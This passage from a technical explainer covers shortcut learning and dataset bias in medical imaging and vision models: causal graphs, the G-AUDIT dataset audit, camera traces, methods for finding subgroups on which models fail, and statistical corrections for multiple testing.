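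To find out when this works, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, with red or blue noise across the top of the image as the misleading cue. The last two columns are for test images in which the cues no longer predicted the label:

| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with the link broken | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour correlated with the label | 94% | 72% | 38% |
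| Balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, but with a second cue nobody balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, but the label also affects the colour | 90% | 67% | 0% |

Balancing the colours worked almost perfectly when the graph was simple. In the third row, a green cross in a corner of the image also correlated with the label, and balancing the colours left that correlation in place. A developer who balances the data by hospital but has no record of which scanner was used has the same problem.

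In the last row, the noise had a particular colour only if both the label and the hidden factor were zero. The colour therefore still revealed information about the label even when the label and the factor were independent. A medical counterpart might be image contrast, which depends on both the scanner and the disease.

### Does the image cause the label?

Castro and colleagues argue that developers should determine the causal direction between image and label before they choose a method. To do this, developers imagine editing the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label, and the task is causal. If it couldn't, and the disease that the label records affects the image, the task is anticausal.

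The same photograph of a mole can be used for a causal or an anticausal prediction task. Changing the photograph would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result is anticausal. A dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious", based on looking at the mole, could change with the picture, so predicting that verdict is causal. Predicting the outlines that doctors draw around tumours on brain scans is also causal, and a network trained on these outlines learns to copy how the doctors draw rather than to find the tumour's true edge.

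Labels from radiologists' reports, like those at Mount Sinai, are harder to classify because the radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the patient's blood results. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) also describes a set of annotated medical notes whose causal direction is ambiguous.

The direction matters because it affects what can stay constant when a tool moves to a new hospital. In an anticausal task, the disease may look the same everywhere while its frequency changes. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the training data. If 30% of the training patients are ill but only 10% of the new hospital's patients will be, each ill training patient gets a weight of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 and each healthy one 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. In a causal task, the labelling rule itself may differ between hospitals. Reweighting can't correct for that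 without further assumptions, so someone may have to relabel the images.

Two other changes are hard to correct. The disease may affect the body differently in the new population, and Castro and colleagues think this can't be corrected without strong assumptions. The new hospital may also use different scanners. Developers can try to standardise the images, but the COVID-19 experiments with brightness showed that standardising one property can leave others unchanged.

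### Three kinds of dataset bias

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2024, start from groups of patients instead of hospitals, though a group can also be everyone scanned at one site. They describe three ways in which group membership can become linked to the label:

- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group. In their example, unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how often skin cancer appears in each racial group's data. Rebalancing or collecting more data can help.
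- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different in each group, for example because one region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage. They know of no general remedy except better data.
- **Annotation:** similar patients get different labels. Software that reads English reports better than Spanish ones would cause this. The remedy is consistent relabelling.

The pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and NIH probably had all three, since the hospitals differed in pneumonia rates, severity of illness and labelling. The engineered cohorts suggest that the difference in pneumonia rates caused most of the problem. But balancing the recorded labels can't correct for labels that mean different things at different hospitals.

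A network can learn one group's labelling errors only if it can recognise the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports an experiment that relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. When a classifier's AUC for identifying the group from the image was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, apparently because the network applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group generally fell. Every attribute tested on chest X-rays (age, sex and race) was above that level, and hospitals are even easier to recognise.

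### When forced invariance removes real signal

For each harmful link, Jones and colleagues give a legitimate one with the same graph. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so age predicts it in brain scans just as race predicts skin cancer in the example above. A network forced to ignore age would lose real information. The data look alike in both cases, but the links differ in whether they will persist where doctors use the tool. This fits the definition in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), where a correlation is spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

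*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses this to prove a limit on methods that remove group information from a network's internal representations. Removal has an effect only if the information helped predict the label in training, and it is harmless only if the information doesn't help at test time. These conditions can't both hold when training and test data follow the same distribution. Assuming an idealised network with unlimited data, the method can therefore only match or lower accuracy on an ordinary random split. In experiments on five medical datasets, accuracy on such splits stayed about the same or fell.

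As with the asthma term, a fall in accuracy on an internal test is therefore not a reason to keep a true shortcut. In experiments that paired biased training data with unbiased test data, removal helped mainly with presentation disparities in images that clearly revealed the group, and did little for the other two kinds of disparity.

That result does not fit well with the views of Jones and colleagues, who suggested this family of methods for prevalence disparities and doubted that presentation disparities had a general remedy. However, the experiments created presentation disparities by corrupting one group's images, and such corruption may be easier to undo than a real difference in disease stage. The graph can still rule out a method, but it can't guarantee that a method it permits will work.

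What to make invariant also depends on the graph. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proves that in an anticausal task, a model that ignores the cue gives scores that are independent of the cue among people with the same label. In a causal task with a confounder, the scores are independent of the cue overall.

The two-hospital example shows the harm in confusing these. A perfect model flags the 300 ill patients at hospital A and the 100 at hospital B, so it treats ill patients alike at both. If the model must instead have the same alarm rate everywhere, say 200 patients at each hospital, it will miss at least 100 ill patients at A and wrongly flag at least 100 healthy ones at B.

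Remedies can also interfere with each other. Schrouff and colleagues predicted the helpfulness of product reviews, which is a causal task. Penalizing dependence on the cue made accuracy stable on the original data. On balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less stable, because balancing had created a new link between the cue and the useful parts of the text.

### What recorded data can't settle

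Some methods try to find misleading cues without being given a list of them. Arjovsky and colleagues train on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If cows stand on grass in 90% of one collection and 80% of another, the link between cows and grass varies, so the method should discard it.

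This requires the link to vary. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls that assumption crucial and uses training sets deliberately built with different strengths of correlation. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, for a simplified linear model with unlimited data, the method finds the right features if there are more environments than dimensions of misleading features. Otherwise it relies on misleading features, and a model that uses only those can achieve a lower training loss than the correct model. Two hospitals can easily differ in markers, contrast, sharpness and posture, which is too many misleading dimensions for two environments.

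The variety of the environments can matter more than their number. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how differently the environments shift the misleading features. In one class of models, halving that difference quadruples the data the method needs. If there is no difference, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A newer method, in *From Training to Deployment* (2026), has the related requirement that the environments differ from a reference environment by unequal amounts.

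These methods therefore fail when a cue accompanies the disease in every recorded hospital. Suppose a small bright spot appears on 90% of ill patients' X-rays and 10% of healthy patients' X-rays, at every hospital. The disease may produce the spot, or the spot may be a metal tag that staff attach when the referral note mentions a cough. Both explanations predict the same data, but under the second, the spot becomes useless for diagnosis once the staff change their routine.

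Editing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with markers, shows whether the model uses the spot, but not why the spot accompanies the disease. Finding out why requires changing how the images are acquired. For example, staff could attach tags at random for a month to test whether the spot still predicts illness.

Using outside knowledge often takes less work than running an experiment. For example, we already know that lungs don't produce metal letters. Guo's method similarly uses physics to decide which objects could be relevant to a car. Outside knowledge is not enough for cues like contrast and sharpness, because both disease and equipment can change them.

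### How far to trust the graph

Outside knowledge can also be wrong, and then so is the graph. Castro and colleagues accept that identifying the right assumptions is the real challenge. There is still good reason to draw the graph. Jones and colleagues argue that every method for reducing bias makes causal assumptions, and that writing them down lets a radiologist or an engineer dispute them.

Data can sometimes show that a causal graph is wrong. If the hospital were the only link between image source and pneumonia, an image's source within Mount Sinai wouldn't predict the disease. It does, because the wards had more pneumonia than the emergency department and used different machines, so the graph needs another node for the department. This check is possible only because someone had recorded which department each image came from.

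Without such a record, the best evidence of a hidden confounder may be a remedy that fails. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. After they balanced the two, accuracy was 84% overall but only 67% in the worst group. They then returned to the unbalanced data and penalised the network for depending on gender among people with the same hair colour. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 31% to 15%, which they took as a sign of another, unrecorded confounder. But the penalised runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, more than the drop, and the result doesn't indicate what the missing variable might be.

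## Auditing a dataset before any model is trained

Schrouff and colleagues had to train several networks before a failed remedy suggested that a variable was missing. Researchers can audit a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model by measuring whether a feature predicts the label and whether a network can detect it in the input. A feature can become a shortcut only if both are true.

Drenkow and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), built an audit called G-AUDIT. It scores every recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or image size, on utility (how much information the attribute gives about the label) and detectability (how well a network can read the attribute from the input). Attributes that score high on both need investigation.

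*npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) reports the same main findings for images and text.

### Utility in bits

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

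MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, which measures how uncertain someone is about the label before seeing anything else. A label that is "ill" for half the patients has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left after learning the attribute A.

In the marker example, the marker gives the right label for 90% of patients, and half of all patients are ill. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, so the marker's mutual information with the label is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Other rates of agreement give these values:

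| Attribute agrees with a balanced label | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 bits |
| 63% | 0.05 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

Even low mutual information between the hospital and the label can matter, especially when the disease is rare. In the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and NIH, the label has only 0.48 bits of entropy, and the hospital accounts for 0.15 bits. Yet ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of about 0.86.

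Drenkow and colleagues scale the mutual information between an attribute and the label by their entropies, so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. They also correct for chance, because an attribute with many values can match the label by accident. In the extreme case, a patient number that never repeats identifies every label in the dataset but doesn't help a model predict the label of a new patient. The correction reduces its utility to zero.

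### Reading the attribute from the input

To measure detectability, the researchers divide the data into equal parts. They train a helper network on all but one part to predict the attribute from the input, then record its predictions for the remaining part. They repeat this for each part so that every example has a prediction. Detectability is the adjusted mutual information between the predicted and true values of the attribute.

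The disease can inflate the detectability score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients in a dataset have melanoma and that family history of melanoma agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of all patients. Suppose also that family history leaves no trace in a photograph apart from the melanoma. A helper network that recognised every melanoma could then predict family history correctly 90% of the time, and the detectability of family history would be 0.53 instead of zero.

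When the disease affects the image, the researchers therefore separate the examples by label and train one helper on the melanomas and another on the benign lesions, so that recognising melanoma doesn't help either network. But the preprint describes pooling the predictions before scoring them, which can reintroduce the leak. In the example, helpers that had learned nothing would predict "yes" for every melanoma and "no" for every benign lesion, so the pooled score would be 0.53 again. Scoring each group separately would be safer. The problem is minor for attributes with low utility, because this leak can't carry more information about the label than the attribute does.

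Separating the data by label is a mistake when the input influences the label, as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition. The label is then a common effect of the input and the attribute, so comparing only examples with the same label could create a false link between the two, like the one between pneumonia and enlarged hearts in the clinic's archive. For such tasks, the researchers train a single helper on all the examples together.

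### Image size and year in the skin data

The researchers audited ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
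| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The helper networks received every image resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so they couldn't read the original dimensions directly. The pixels must have kept traces of the resizing, or of something that varied with the original size, such as the camera.

The top three attributes have low utility. On a balanced label, a yes-or-no cue with a utility of 0.05 would be right only about 63% of the time. Age has only slightly lower utility, but the difference in detectability is larger. A network can recover the year from an image much more easily than the patient's age. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no utility, so using it as a shortcut would not improve a network's predictions. The network could still perform worse on dark skin if the dataset contains few examples of it.

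The more familiar F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would have ranked the attributes differently. The researchers averaged it over each attribute's categories, and the helpers scored higher on sex (0.736) than on image width (0.510). But sex is easier to guess because it has only two categories, while width has many. Mutual information adjusts for this difference.

The audit left out every image with a missing attribute value. If one clinic never recorded skin colour, the audit would have excluded all its images and missed any pattern its cameras had introduced. The asthma project's blood tests showed that a missing value can itself be a cue, so keeping "missing" as a category would be better.

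ICT&health illustrates G-AUDIT with skin images from a cancer clinic and a general practice, which used different cameras. One of them also regularly included rulers in its photographs. The preprint's audit had no column for clinic, camera or ruler. Year and image size could indicate the clinic and camera, but an auditor would need to label the rulers before G-AUDIT could score them.

### Clinical notes and intensive care

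The second dataset contained 5,201 excerpts from medical records at Johns Hopkins. Each excerpt consisted of a keyword, such as "claims" or "refused", and the ten words on either side. The models' task was to recognise language that stigmatises a patient, for example by implying that the patient is lying. The task had three versions, covering credibility, compliance, and appearance or demeanour.

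For compliance and appearance, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat women or Black patients differently, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. For credibility, all three attributes had low utility, but sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other two tasks. Earlier work on the same data had found that sex in the credibility task was the only demographic attribute researchers could recover from the models above baseline.

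Because the causal direction of these tasks is ambiguous, Drenkow and colleagues calculated detectability with and without separating the examples by label. The results differed little, which is reassuring, but the comparison covered only three attributes.

The third dataset had 34,386 intensive care records, with 40 features for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature, which was recorded as a negative number. Use of a ventilator or of drugs that support blood pressure was also highly detectable. Experts have to judge whether a model should use these attributes, because they indicate severe illness but also reflect doctors' decisions, as intensive care did for patients with asthma.

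The researchers compared each attribute's detectability with how well they could recover that attribute from a network they had trained to predict death. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 for six types of helper model. Detectability therefore seems to predict what a trained model will encode, at least in these data, but this comparison does not show whether the model relies on that information.

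### Planting a watermark to estimate the damage

A utility of 0.05 doesn't tell a doctor how badly a model could fail. Drenkow and colleagues translate it into a loss of AUC by planting a shortcut of their own:

1. They create an artificial yes-or-no attribute that is identical to the label, then reverse it for a random share of the examples. The more they reverse, the lower its utility.
2. They add the attribute to the input in a form that a model can't miss, such as a watermark at a fixed position in the image.
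3. They train a model on these data and test it on images where the watermark follows the same pattern as in training.
4. They test it again on images where the watermark always indicates the wrong answer, and calculate how far the AUC falls.

Repeating this with different shares gives a curve of loss against utility. The researchers then find the point on the curve that matches each real attribute. The worst-case loss was about 0.2 for year and image size in the skin data, and it also reached 0.2 for some intensive-care attributes.

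For a single attribute, this estimate is probably pessimistic. The watermark matched the correct label about 63% of the time in training but the wrong label for every patient in the second test, a more extreme version of the markers at the hospital with the reversed pattern. A new clinic is unlikely to reverse a correlation so completely, and real attributes are harder to detect than the watermark.

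The estimate isn't an upper bound for the whole dataset, because the planted watermark represents only one cue and a network can combine several weak ones, as Bissoto and colleagues suspected of their skin-lesion networks. The curve also depends on the model the researchers train. They call the result an approximate upper bound, but the preprint reports no test on new clinics to check whether real losses stay below it.

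### Camera traces in everyday photographs

Image size is highly detectable in non-medical images too. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) studied 47 vision encoders, which are general-purpose networks that convert an image into numbers for other models to use. The study examined whether those numbers reveal which camera took the image.

A photograph's content could reveal the camera's manufacturer, because people photograph birds and kitchens with different equipment. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each photograph, which left the encoders almost unable to recognise what it showed. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, and tested it on other photographers' images. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy exceeded 20% for all the encoders that had learned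 from images with captions, and 30% for some. This is too low for reliable identification, but the encoders had only a thin border of each photograph.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) traced networks' ability to recognise JPEG compression settings and camera manufacturers to correlations in the training data. The researchers linked the categories in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, to different JPEG settings and varied the strength of the link. Networks trained without a link could barely tell the settings apart. Those trained with stronger links were better at this and at identifying the camera's manufacturer, which the researchers hadn't linked to anything.

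Natural correlations have a similar effect. Among captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million such images, with weaker, typical and stronger correlations between topic and camera settings. Camera differences interfered most with recognising content in the networks trained on the set with the strongest correlations.

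Blurring images, varying their colours and turning some grey during training reduced the problem. So did adding a layer to the finished network and training it to hide the compression setting. Together, these methods lowered one network's accuracy at naming the manufacturer from 23.8% to 18.9%, while its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.2% to 76.5%. The added layer also hid traces other than compression, so it may help with cues that nobody has recorded. But 18.9% is still well above chance, and blurring an X-ray might also remove faint signs of disease.

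These results suggest that a network can probably infer at least some acquisition details from almost any image. The risk then depends largely on their utility, meaning how well they predict the label. An auditor can calculate utility only if someone kept a record of those details.

### Comparing how groups learn

G-AUDIT assumes that the recorded label is correct. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant et al., 2025) introduces AEquity, a tool that can help identify a bad label. AEquity uses small samples to estimate a learning curve for each demographic group, which shows how a model improves with more data. Differences between the curves help a developer decide whether to collect more data from the disadvantaged group or choose a different label for the model to predict.

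Health costs, for example, are a bad label for medical need. A hospital might use predicted costs to decide who needs extra care. But the health system has historically underserved Black patients and spent too little on their care, so a model trained on costs will direct too few resources to them. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this.

Using AEquity's results to guide the collection of chest X-rays reduced the differences in AUC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For Black patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, a measure of bias based on missed cases fell by 0.188, or one third.

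AEquity is less suited to finding shortcuts. Someone has to choose the groups, and a shortcut can make a group look easy to learn. If nearly all the ill patients in one group had chest drains, a model would learn that group quickly, and the developer might collect data from other groups instead. G-AUDIT could flag the drains if the dataset recorded them.

### What experts still have to judge

Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have found cues such as X-ray watermarks and chest drains automatically and more efficiently than manual inspection. For drains, this is true only if the dataset has a column recording them, and the NIH data had none. At best, a recorded attribute can give indirect evidence of an unrecorded one, as image size does of the camera.

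Legitimate features also score high on utility and detectability. If a pneumonia dataset recorded how hazy the lungs looked, haziness would score high on both, as it should. Age has some utility in the skin data partly because older people are more likely to get skin cancer. The researchers therefore leave experts to decide which attributes are reasonable features and which are flaws in the data.

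The audit can also miss recorded cues, because it scores attributes one at a time. Suppose all patients scanned on an old scanner on the ward or a new one in the emergency department are ill, and all other patients are healthy. If all four combinations of scanner and department are equally common, neither attribute has any utility alone, but together they determine the label. An auditor can add a column for each pair of attributes, but 40 attributes make 780 pairs.

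Rare cues get low scores too. If 1% of the images in a balanced dataset have a watermark and all of them come from ill patients, the watermark gives only 0.01 bits of information about the diagnosis. A model could still learn to classify every patient whose image has that watermark as ill.

Drenkow and colleagues warn that the sizes of the scores are hard to compare between datasets, so a regulator can't set one limit that every product must meet. An expert can use the ranking to decide where to look first.

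### What a collector would have to keep

The cases so far suggest a list of records that a dataset would need before an audit could test for the same problems:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hospital, department, machine and software | Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different X-ray machines |
| Exposure, original size, compression, sharpening and resizing | Networks can detect these even when people can't |
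| Reason for the image or test, and its time | Doctors order tests at night for patients who worry them |
| Treatment before the image, with times | Chest drains and intensive care follow a diagnosis |
| Markers, text, ink, rulers and tubes in the image | These usually have no column unless someone labels them |
| Who or what assigned the label, and from which evidence | Pneumonia labels meant different things at different hospitals |
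| Why the dataset includes each example, and what it leaves out | COVID-19 collections took each class from a different source |
| Reason for each missing value | A doctor may have thought the test unnecessary |
| For driving, the location, road layout, weather and the car's own motion | Pedestrians away from crossings need a separate count |

Some of these records take almost no effort to collect. Cameras write the manufacturer, exposure and focal length into each image file as Exif tags, but Ramos and colleagues note that most datasets don't include them. About 40 million of the roughly two billion web images in Re-LAION-2B have these tags. Other records, such as labels for every ruler or the reason a doctor didn't order a test, take a person's time to produce.

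Collectors have to save most of this information at the start. Once they have resized the images and deleted the originals, an auditor may be unable to recover the settings. Detailed records can also identify patients, which is why Johns Hopkins can't share its clinical notes. Outside auditors would have to run the audit inside the hospital or rely on the hospital's own results.

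## Searching for the subgroups on which a model fails

A dataset audit measures what a network could exploit. After training the network, developers can also look for what the misclassified images have in common. That is how a radiologist noticed that a pneumothorax network often missed patients without chest drains. Slice discovery methods try to automate this search.

Engineers can search for these subgroups in two ways. They can list properties in advance, such as time of day or clothing colour, label every test image for them, and measure the error rate for each combination. This finds only failures linked to the properties they listed. Alternatively, an algorithm can group the model's errors by similarity, and a person or a language model then works out what the errors in each group have in common. This can reveal unexpected failures, but it can also produce groups that nobody can describe.

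### Grouping the errors first

Much of the later work on grouping builds on *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Domino takes a trained model and a set of labelled images that the model hasn't trained on, and works in three steps:

1. It converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, using a network such as CLIP that has learned to match images with captions. Similar images get similar numbers, and so does a text that describes them.
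2. It sorts the images into clusters whose members have similar embeddings, correct labels and model predictions. If a bird detector reports birds in empty skies, those skies can form a cluster.
3. It compares each cluster with the embeddings of candidate phrases and returns the closest ones as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, a method for finding subgroups on which a model fails, on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case contained known weak subgroups, created by making a subgroup rare, mislabelling part of it, or correlating another feature with the label. Domino found 36% of these subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name in 35% of cases.

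Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tried to make the groups more coherent. They link each image to its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, then choose the group of images that maximises

total loss + λ × number of links within the group

up to a fixed group size. The constant λ sets how much coherence counts relative to the size of the errors. On the benchmark's correlation slices, 47% of the ten images that the method ranked highest belonged to the planted slice, compared with 36% for Domino.

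They also applied the method to a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Its average precision, which summarises missed objects and false alarms, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall but 53.8% in the group the method found. For traffic lights, the figures were 69.2% and 57.3%. The sample images from both groups were all taken at night, whereas images chosen only for their high loss showed no common pattern.

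### What people read into a group

A group of errors is useful only if someone can describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images produced by Domino and a similar algorithm and asked them where an object detector was failing. The researchers then checked 180 of these descriptions against new images that matched them.

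People's descriptions were more often correct when they were shown the algorithms' groups than when they were shown a random sample of errors. But the number of images in a group that matched a description didn't predict whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same group differently.

A coherent group of errors can be misleading. If 80% of the stop signs in a dataset stand in snow, about 80% of the missed ones will too, even if snow makes no difference to the detector. Before blaming the snow, an engineer needs to compare the detector's miss rate on snowy signs with its miss rate on the rest.

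*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to help with the descriptions. It clusters a detector's errors by the appearance of the object and its surroundings. One model answers questions about each image, and another summarises the answers into an explanation for the cluster. Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried the system, and three of them used it to examine a car detector trained on everyday photographs.

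VISLIX found 13 slices for the car detector, one of them at airports. According to its explanation, the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars there, and luggage carts hid some of the real cars. One specialist noticed that some of the "errors" were correct detections of cars that the annotator had not marked. Some explanations were also wrong. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but they more likely hid part of the animal.

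Another specialist suspected that snow caused errors and searched the errors for it. The resulting slice had five false alarms and eight missed cars. Its recall (the share of cars detected) was 0.27, compared with 0.78 overall. That means only three cars were correctly detected, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from 0.06 to 0.61. Because the search starts from errors and adds only the correct detections that look similar to them, 0.27 isn't the recall for all cars in snow.

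### Labelling first, then searching

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start with a list of properties from a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For pedestrians, these include age, clothing colour and whether something hides part of the person. CLIP then labels each pedestrian by choosing the text that fits best, such as "young" or "adult".

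This turns the images into a table, which a search algorithm called SliceLine can process. SliceLine calculates the error rate for each label and each pair of labels, and ranks the slices by a score:

score = 0.95 × (e_S − e_D)/e_D − 0.05 × (|D| − |S|)/|S|

Here e_S and e_D are the error rates in the slice and in the whole dataset, and |S| and |D| are their sizes. Suppose the overall error rate is 5%. A slice with a 10% error rate that contains a tenth of the images scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. A slice with a 20% error rate but only 2% of the images scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.40, so it ranks lower despite having twice the error rate. A slice with 1% of the images needs more than six times the average error rate to score above zero. Penalizing small slices protects against chance results, but it also ranks rare dangers lower.

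### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP makes mistakes, and these blur the difference between slices. Take an invented model that fails on 30% of people with hats and 5% of people without. Of the images that CLIP labels "hat", only 60% show one, and of those it labels "no hat", 95% really have none. The error rates that an engineer sees are then:

- **Labelled "hat":** 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 5% = 20%
- **Labelled "no hat":** 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.25%

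The weakness looks smaller than it is. But if the engineer knows how often each label is right, these are two equations with two unknowns. Call the observed error rates a and b, and the shares of correct "hat" and "no hat" labels p and q. The true error rate for hats is:

[a × q − b × (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

This gives (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.0625 × 0.40)/0.55 = 30%, the correct value. To estimate p and q for the driving data, Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 images by hand for each label, which leaves some uncertainty. If p were really 50%, the same observed error rates would imply a true rate of 35%. If p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information, and the method discards the slice.

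The correction also assumes that CLIP's errors are unrelated to the tested model's errors. This assumption can fail, for example when darkness causes both models to make errors. The full formula has terms for related errors, but estimating them takes extensive manual checking, so the correction omits them.

They could test the correction on a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs that already had accurate labels. The tested model had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it often named an object instead when the person wore a hat. These are four of the seven slices that the method ranked highest:

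| Slice | Error rate from CLIP's labels | After correction | From the accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hats | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Young people with hats | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| People with hats, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| People with hats, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

The correction brought the estimated error closer to the true value for five of the seven slices, but the corrected estimate was too high for six. The researchers argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for a first warning, but an overestimate could lead a developer with limited time to work on the wrong slice.

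On this dataset, Domino's worst group contained 64% of all the photographs in which the model missed the person, and its descriptions were too general to use. A developer given the description "women with hats" would at least know what data to collect.

### Weak slices among pedestrians

For driving data, the researchers cropped each pedestrian from the image before labelling. They left out the smallest crops because neither CLIP nor a person could label them reliably, and because size would have dominated the results. This filter removes distant people, but it can also remove children and people who are mostly hidden.

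For a detector tested on BDD100K, the worst of the five top-ranked slices had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with an average of about 6%. For a model tested on Cityscapes, the figures were 10% and 1.5%. Both models' weak slices often involved skin colour, clothing colour and partly hidden people. Many images in the two datasets are dark or grey, so these properties may matter partly because they lower the contrast between a person and the background.

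The third model, tested on railway images, had a slice with a corrected error rate of 100%, and age was a significant weakness. This result is less reliable because only an estimated 42% of the people CLIP labelled "young" were young. Because 97% of the "adult" labels were correct, the correction formula divides by 0.42 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.39, which magnifies any error in the other figures.

### Ten properties, 1,024 combinations

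Using a longer list of properties catches more weaknesses but leaves fewer test images for each combination. Ten yes-or-no properties have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images has fewer than ten images per combination on average. Developers usually also want broader slices, such as all images taken at night. Each property can then be yes, no or unspecified, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 slices. Limiting the search to one or two properties at a time reduces this to 200 slices but misses failures that occur only when three conditions are combined.

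Error rates measured on small slices are also imprecise. If a model fails on 3 of 30 images, its measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 27%. With 30 failures in 300 images, the interval narrows to 7% to 14%.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) presents a faster way to search for slices, or groups of images with shared properties, on which a model fails. A language model proposes properties of the object, its background and the whole image, then labels every image. The search starts with single properties and adds one at a time. If a slice has fewer than ten images, every narrower slice inside it does too, so the algorithm can skip them all. This and other shortcuts made the search for slices with four properties about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

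The output is hard to use, though. For the detector YOLOv8, HiBug2 reported 4,808 weak slices from 2,481 road images. The slices overlap heavily, so they can't be 4,808 separate faults. Chen and colleagues retrained an image classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated slices.

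### False discoveries

Among thousands of slices, some will look weak by chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of images of every kind, so it has no weak slices. HiBug2 flags a slice when performance is 20 percentage points below average, which for a slice of ten images means at least three errors. That happens 7% of the time, so 1,000 such slices would produce about 70 false alarms. A slice of 30 images needs at least nine errors to be flagged, which has a 0.2% chance of happening.

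Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. The usual approach starts with a p-value for each slice, the chance of seeing at least that many errors if the slice were no worse than average. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of slices. With 200 slices of 30 images each, a slice would then need 11 errors to be flagged. A slice with a true error rate of 25%, two and a half times the average, would reach 11 errors only about one time in ten, so the correction would miss most weaknesses of that size.

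The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m slices from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/m, and keeps every slice up to that point. On average, no more than 5% of the slices it keeps are false discoveries, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Tests on overlapping slices may not meet that condition. A simpler safeguard is to search one part of the data and confirm the result on another.

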